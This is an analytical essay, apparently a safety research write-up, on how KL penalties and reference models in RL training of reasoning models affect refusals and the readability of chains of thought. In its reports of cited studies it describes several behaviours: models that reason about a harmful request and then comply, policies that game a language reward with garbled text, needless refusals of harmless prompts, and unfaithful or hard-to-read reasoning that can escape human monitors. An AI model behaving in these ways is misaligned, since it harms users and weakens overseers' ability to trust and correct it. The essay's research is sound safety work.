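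The comparison also doesn't show that distillation removed refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that DeepSeek made its 7B and 8B distilled models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and documents no safety training for the distilled models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often gave harmful answers in Cho's tests, so the 7B distilled model may comply with harmful requests because it never learned to refuse them reliably.

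Kini and colleagues found that the divergence between DeepScaleR and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was 8.5 on questions about current events, 19.3 on harmless ethics questions and 346 on toxicity prompts. These are totals over whole responses, so differences in length explain some of the variation. But a developer who saw only the current-events figure would have badly underestimated the toxicity figure, and the same could happen with a KL measured on maths. Kini and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence on prompts where trustworthiness matters. This adds little work, because the developer only has to score a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint, without training on them.

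### A drop at the end of the reasoning

A reasoning model can recognise a harmful request in its chain of thought and still comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which this happens. They studied models trained with RLVR, including QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1 and Phi-4-Reasoning, and distilled models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including three from DeepSeek.

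They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state at one token and estimates the probability that the model will refuse. They trained it on 256 examples, taking refusals from a set of harmful requests and ordinary answers from a set of everyday conversations. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

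In the models that did badly on safety tests, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and lead into the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on the tests, had little or no cliff.

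The probe may detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse, because all its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and all its examples of ordinary answers came from harmless conversations. That would explain the high readings during the reasoning, but not the drop at the end, when the subject is still the same. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of these heads brought the success rate of attacks below 10%, which suggests that the models had kept some ability to refuse.

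The cliff occurs at the tokens that close the reasoning. These are nearly the same in every response, so a maths run applies the KL penalty to them thousands of times. But once a maths solution is finished, both the policy and the reference should give these tokens a probability close to 1, which makes the penalty on them close to zero. If the policy starts to lose its refusals at these tokens on harmful requests, the maths responses may show no sign of it.

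The length of the reasoning may also matter. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. Reinforcement learning on maths usually makes reasoning longer, so it could weaken refusals without changing any other behaviour. The GRPO penalty wouldn't discourage longer reasoning, because it is averaged per token. But the study compares finished models rather than checkpoints from a single run, so it doesn't show that reasoning training created the cliff.

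### How the opening sentence can decide the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied how written reasoning affects refusals. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four models: DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought, and for each chain, five final answers. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain than when they followed different ones, so the reasoning influences whether a model refuses.

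To find where in a reasoning chain the outcome forms, the researchers picked the 32 prompts for which the choice of chain made the most difference. They kept the first sentence of a chain and regenerated the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In the distilled Llama-8B, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it formed more gradually, possibly because OpenAI had trained that model to reason about written safety policies.

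For one prompt about identity theft, the distilled model's average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when its reasoning began by trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same openings had similar effects on the distilled Qwen-7B.

These findings seem to conflict with the refusal cliff, since both studies included the distilled Llama-8B. They may be compatible if the opening sentence determines whether the model reaches the cliff. Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose prompts on which the model was undecided, whereas Yin's prompts included many plainly harmful requests.

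Since the model decides early in its response whether to refuse, maths training could damage refusals by changing how responses open. A sample maths solution in *DeepSeek-R1* begins, "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", which is close to the opening that led to compliance. Rewarding that style on maths could make it more common on harmful requests. A penalty measured on maths prompts wouldn't counteract this if the reference already opens its maths solutions that way. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to check by counting how often responses to harmful prompts open this way during a maths run.

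Even a penalty on the harmful prompt itself might be too weak. Suppose the reference uses the compliant opening 20% of the time and the policy uses it 60% of the time, but both continue the same way after any given opening. At the 98% compliance rate, harmful answers rise from about 20% to 59%. The divergence over the whole response is only 0.38 nats, because the two models differ only in how often they use each opening. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0004.

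### Adding prompts where the reference matters

The direct remedy is to include harmful requests in training. If every response to them earns the same reward, the optimal policy refuses as often as the reference does, which makes a safety-tuned reference worth having. The developer can also give these prompts a larger KL coefficient, β, than the maths problems. Suppose a policy's refusal rate has slipped from the reference's 95% to 80%. The divergence, counting only whether a response refuses, is 0.14 nats, so the penalty is 0.00014 at β = 0.001 and 0.014 at β = 0.1. The larger coefficient would hold back reasoning only indirectly, because both kinds of prompt train the same weights.

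Adding training data to preserve existing abilities is an old idea. In 2022, OpenAI found that training InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered its scores on some standard language tests. Mixing in updates on pretraining text during reinforcement learning restored more of the lost ability than raising the KL coefficient did, even though the KL penalty already used a suitable reference model.

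In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to refusals. They start from a finished reasoning model and precede each harmful prompt with an instruction that identifies it as harmful and tells the model to refuse. The model then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless prompts as usual. The researchers discard responses that a separate safety classifier flags as unsafe, then train the model on the rest without the added instruction.

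The model writes the responses itself so that the training targets stay close to what it would already write. As with correct answers in *RL's Razor*, the closest policy that is always safe is the original model restricted to its safe answers. If the model answers a harmful prompt safely with probability α, this policy's divergence from the original is −log α, or 2.3 nats for α = 0.1. Refusals written by another model usually require a larger change. The added instruction departs somewhat from this ideal but yields many more usable refusals. Without it, Lee and colleagues kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe, which excludes 97% of prompts that the model answers safely half the time. Qwen3-8B's average safety score (lower is better) was then 21.3%, slightly worse than the original 19.6%. With the instruction, it was 4.5%.

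On HarmBench, ThinkSafe reduced harmful responses from 35.1% to 9.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.3% to 27.1% for DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B. Average reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4% for Qwen and stayed within 0.2 points for Llama. The method relies on what the model has already learned about which requests to refuse, so it may not work on a base model.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version with a KL penalty on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On harmless prompts, this version replaces ordinary imitation with the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, computed on text from the original model. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* also uses the forward direction. The table compares this version with other methods, including GRPO with a reward from a safety classifier. The safety score averages three rates of harmful responses and one rate of needless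 refusals, so lower is better.

| Method | Safety score (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2 | 45.0 | |
| GRPO with a safety reward | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| Self-distillation on fresh samples | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with KL on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the model learns to refuse from the data, while the reference, the unsafe original model, preserves its ordinary answers and reasoning. A developer with good refusal data therefore doesn't need a safety-tuned reference. The result comes from one small model, though, and the differences of a point or two may not be reliable.

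The effects of refusal data can also spread too far. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Although the harmful training prompts were all political, unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Refusal training on one subject can evidently affect others through shared weights, but not precisely. Adding harmless counterparts of the harmful requests, with a forward KL penalty on them, reduced needless refusals on similar held-out prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful versions fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

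### Rewarding safety directly

A safety reward needs a similar balance of prompts. In early runs for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone quickly reached the maximum reward, and the model's reasoning became much shorter. Adding harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness reduced needless refusals while keeping the model safe. Reinforcement learning for safety need not hurt reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports 49.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, after such training, compared with 49.2% before it and 47.5% after supervised safety training.

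In its last stage of reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1* used reasoning problems together with 66,000 general questions and 12,000 questions about harmlessness. The helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, but the safety reward covered the whole response, including the chain of thought.

The KL penalty probably contributed little to safety at this stage. If DeepSeek still replaced the reference every 400 steps, then for most of the final 400 steps, when the general prompts were in use, the reference was an earlier policy that had not yet received any safety reward in that stage. Where the reward made the policy refuse more often, the penalty would have slightly opposed that change. DeepSeek rates the finished model's safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o from May 2024, but reports no matching run without the safety reward.

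## Whether the choice of reference keeps the reasoning readable

People who oversee a reasoning model read its chain of thought to find mistakes, and sometimes to catch intentions that the answer doesn't reveal. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes two ways other models can use this text, which are monitoring the model that wrote it and training smaller models. Neither works well if the text is hard to follow, but a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the reasoning.

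A KL penalty is more likely to protect readability than to protect refusals. A maths run contains almost no harmful requests, but the policy writes out its reasoning on every problem, so the penalty applies directly to the text a developer wants to keep readable.

### What the formula predicts

Among equally correct responses, the optimal policy keeps the same relative probabilities as the reference. Suppose a base model solves a problem correctly in English 10% of the time and correctly in a mixture of English and Chinese 5% of the time. With this model as the reference, a third of the optimal policy's correct responses are mixed, whatever the value of β. If the reference is instead a tuned model that solves the problem correctly in English 30% of the time and correctly in a mixture 0.3% of the time, only about 1% are mixed. The tuned model is the better reference here because a penalty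 towards the base model preserves the mixing.

Training without a penalty can reduce the mixed share of correct responses below the base model's one third. If the base model's three outcomes (correct English, correct mixed and wrong) have separate scores, and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, as in the earlier example with three answers, the more common kind of correct response gains faster. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, only about 4% of its correct responses are mixed. A penalty towards the base model would slowly raise that share again. So a developer who has only a base model as a reference might get more readable reasoning without a penalty. But if mixed responses had been the more common kind at the start, the same process would have nearly eliminated the English ones.

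Real policies can settle on one style in this way. The Qwen2.5-Math models in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) at first solved some problems with Python code and others in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning moved them almost entirely to ordinary language. This made their results worse on one benchmark, Minerva, where code had worked better.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek's models

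R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this happened because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages. If so, a penalty towards the base model was unlikely to prevent it. But R1-Zero is an imperfect test of this, because the base model was its reference for only the first 400 steps.

DeepSeek made two changes for DeepSeek-R1. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples, the edited reasoning traces that produced Dev1. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

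$$
r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}} .
$$

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from the same cold-start data, with and without the language consistency reward. Without the reward, the model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths performance was about the same, and coding performance was slightly lower.

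Readable examples at the start therefore weren't enough to keep the reasoning in one language. It's less clear whether a penalty towards the tuned model would have been enough, since DeepSeek doesn't state the KL setting for this experiment.

At the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1 itself, the penalty is far weaker than the language reward. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens switches language ten times, and each time the policy is almost certain to switch while the reference gives the switch a probability of one in 10,000. K3, the KL estimate in GRPO, is then about 8.2 at each switch. The tokens in between add very little, because after a switch the reference is also likely to continue in the new language. K3 therefore averages about 0.082 nats per token, and multiplying by β gives a penalty of about 0.00008. If a fifth of the words are in the wrong language, the language reward falls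 by 0.2, which is more than 2,000 times the penalty.

A small language reward can be enough to prevent most language mixing. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Mistral AI, reports that early runs without language constraints often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral AI translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and gave an extra reward of 0.1 when a classifier found the same language throughout. The model then followed the user's language with little mixing, and its performance on reasoning tasks did not drop.

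Policies can also exploit language rewards. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a method that combines a language reward with a score from a stronger model that judges the reasoning. The policy often included just enough of the target language to pass a coarse language detector, for example by writing garbled Thai with fragments of English and Chinese.

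A reference could help prevent this kind of exploitation, because garbled text is unlikely under any competent language model. But β would have to be fairly large. If such text averages 5 nats per token, the penalty per token is only 0.005 at β = 0.001, compared with 0.5 at β = 0.1.

### Which checkpoints mix languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counts switches between English and Chinese on 500 MATH problems. The base and instruction-tuned models received each problem in both languages and were asked to reason at length. They almost never switched on the English versions, and the table shows the results for the Chinese ones.

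| Model | Training | Responses with a switch (%) | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 14.8 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4 | 7.22 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2 | 6.20 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction-tuned | 8.4 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
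| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1 | 4.39 | 0.38 |

In the Qwen2.5 rows, the instruction-tuned model mixed languages less than its base model. This supports the assumption behind the worked example, although the difference is smaller than in the example.

R1-Zero switched languages in fewer responses than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token, whereas DeepSeek usually samples. R1-Zero looks worse in the last column than in the switch counts because, although it rarely changed language, a larger share of its text was in the wrong one. DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of words in the right language, so a brief switch lowers R1's reward only slightly.

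Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR causes language mixing, but they call this preliminary because the models also differ in other stages of training.

A reasoning-tuned reference may lead to more language mixing than an ordinary instruction-tuned one. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave logic puzzles in six languages to three of DeepSeek's distilled models and to the related Qwen2.5 and Llama models. They measured mixing by the entropy of the languages in each response, which is zero when every line is in the same language. Average entropy was 0.18 for the distilled 14B model and 0.10 for its Qwen counterpart, 0.26 and 0.17 for the 32B pair, and 0.23 and 0.07 for the 70B Llama pair. NVIDIA's first reference in *Scaling Up RL* was a smaller model from the same distilled family.

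### When mixing helps the model answer

The formula gives the odds between correct responses, so language mixing can increase even at the exact optimum if mixed responses are correct more often. Suppose the reference mixes languages in 10% of its responses, and 40% of its mixed responses are correct but only 20% of its English ones are. Correct mixed responses then make up 4% of all its responses, and correct English ones make up 18%. At a small β, about 18% (4/22) of the optimal policy's responses are mixed, nearly twice the reference's 10%.

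There is some evidence that mixing languages can help. When Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to answer the Chinese MATH problems only in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, though blocking tokens may itself have caused some of the drop. The same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), which covers more than 80,000 reasoning traces, associates accurate switching with correct answers and dense switching with incorrect ones.

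For some users, the most accurate reasoning may be in a language they can't read. Wang and colleagues found that making models reason in the Latin alphabet improved performance on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%. The final answers usually stayed in the user's language even when the reasoning didn't, so someone who reads only the answers could easily miss the language mixing.

Li and colleagues also followed a single training run, Tina-Open-RS1, which started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On English problems, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% within 1,800 steps. They attribute the increase to mixed responses earning higher rewards, an average of 0.438 at the start compared with 0.281 for responses in one language.

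That difference doesn't seem large enough to explain the whole increase. If we treat the scores as accuracy and ignore differences between problems, about 34% of the starting model's correct responses were mixed. An optimal policy with that model as its reference would therefore mix languages in roughly a third of its correct responses. By step 1,200, responses in one language also earned slightly higher rewards (0.611 against 0.555), but mixing continued to spread. The reported shares are all multiples of 1/64, so each may come from as few as 64 responses. Still, the run suggests that holding the policy closer to the starting model could have prevented much of the mixing.

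### Reasoning that becomes hard to follow

Reasoning can become unreadable even when it stays in one language. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported this for several models, including R1. GPT-4o graded the illegibility of R1's reasoning on difficult science questions, giving it an average score of 4.3 and rating 29.4% of the responses above 7.

These results for R1 now look unreliable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell to about 2.3, no response scored above 5, and R1 answered more questions correctly. The original host had probably set up the model badly. Jose accepted that this had contaminated the results but maintained that some of the original paper's other findings were still interesting.

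*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a project from the AI safety research programme SPAR, comes closest to testing the KL penalty. It describes training DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B models with GRPO, using KL coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. Policies trained this way often solved the problem in clear language, then added hundreds of meaningless tokens. At a low sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, their output often stayed readable throughout.

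A large KL divergence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning itself is hard to read. The project's write-up gives no readability scores for the positive coefficients that developers use, and it doesn't compare references.

Sampling temperature may affect readability more than the choice of reference does. At a temperature of 1.5, with an added reward for varied output, the SPAR models began to insert unrelated words such as "Schedulers" into their reasoning, though accuracy held steady or improved. They rarely did this at 1.3 or without the added reward. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning because higher values produced incoherent text.

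No published experiment seems to have trained the same policy towards different references and compared how readable the resulting reasoning is. The grid proposed earlier for refusals could provide this comparison, because the researchers would only need to save the policies' maths responses and measure their readability too.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a test that would suit a comparison of how readable the reasoning stays under each reference. A reader model gets the first part of the reasoning on a maths word problem, without the problem itself, and must predict the final answer. In another version, the model under study makes the prediction. If it predicts the answer much better than other models of similar ability, its reasoning may contain information in a form that only it can use.

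### The pull towards short answers

A KL penalty toward an instruction-tuned model with no reasoning training can make the policy's chain of thought easier to read by removing much of its content. The instruction-tuned model's fine-tuning examples usually contained little reflection or checking, so the penalty discourages both.

As with language mixing, the optimal policy keeps the reference's preference for short solutions when short and long ones are equally correct. On hard problems where only long solutions succeed, the reward favours long solutions. The pull toward short solutions is therefore strongest on problems the reference can already solve briefly.

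In the earlier example with "wait", this pull was weak at β = 0.001, but at β = 0.1 it could discourage checking. If the reference would stop after the first answer 99% of the time and the penalty covers the whole response, a policy that always continues incurs a penalty of 0.46, almost half the reward for a correct answer.

In Li and colleagues' results, instruction tuning doesn't always seem to shorten reasoning. When they asked for long reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 672 tokens on the Chinese problems, compared with 1,041 for its base model. On the English problems, the instruct model averaged 1,009 tokens and the base model 971.

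### Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful

A chain of thought may be readable without being faithful, which means reflecting how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave arguments that seemed coherent each time, so someone who read only one response might see nothing wrong.

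A KL penalty does little to stop a policy from using a hint without mentioning it. Suppose both the policy and the reference use a hint in the prompt to reach their answers, but the hint appears in half of the reference's responses and only 5% of the policy's. If we count only whether a response mentions the hint, the divergence is about 0.5 nats, which is a penalty of 0.0005 at β = 0.001. A much larger β would bring the policy closer to the reference, but the optimal policy would still leave out the hint half the time if mentioning it didn't change the reward.

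Even a KL divergence of zero doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. Suppose the reference relies on each step it writes to work out a sum, while the policy memorised the answer during training but writes the same steps with the same probabilities. The KL penalty is zero because it compares only the probabilities of the text, but the written steps don't explain how the policy got its answer.
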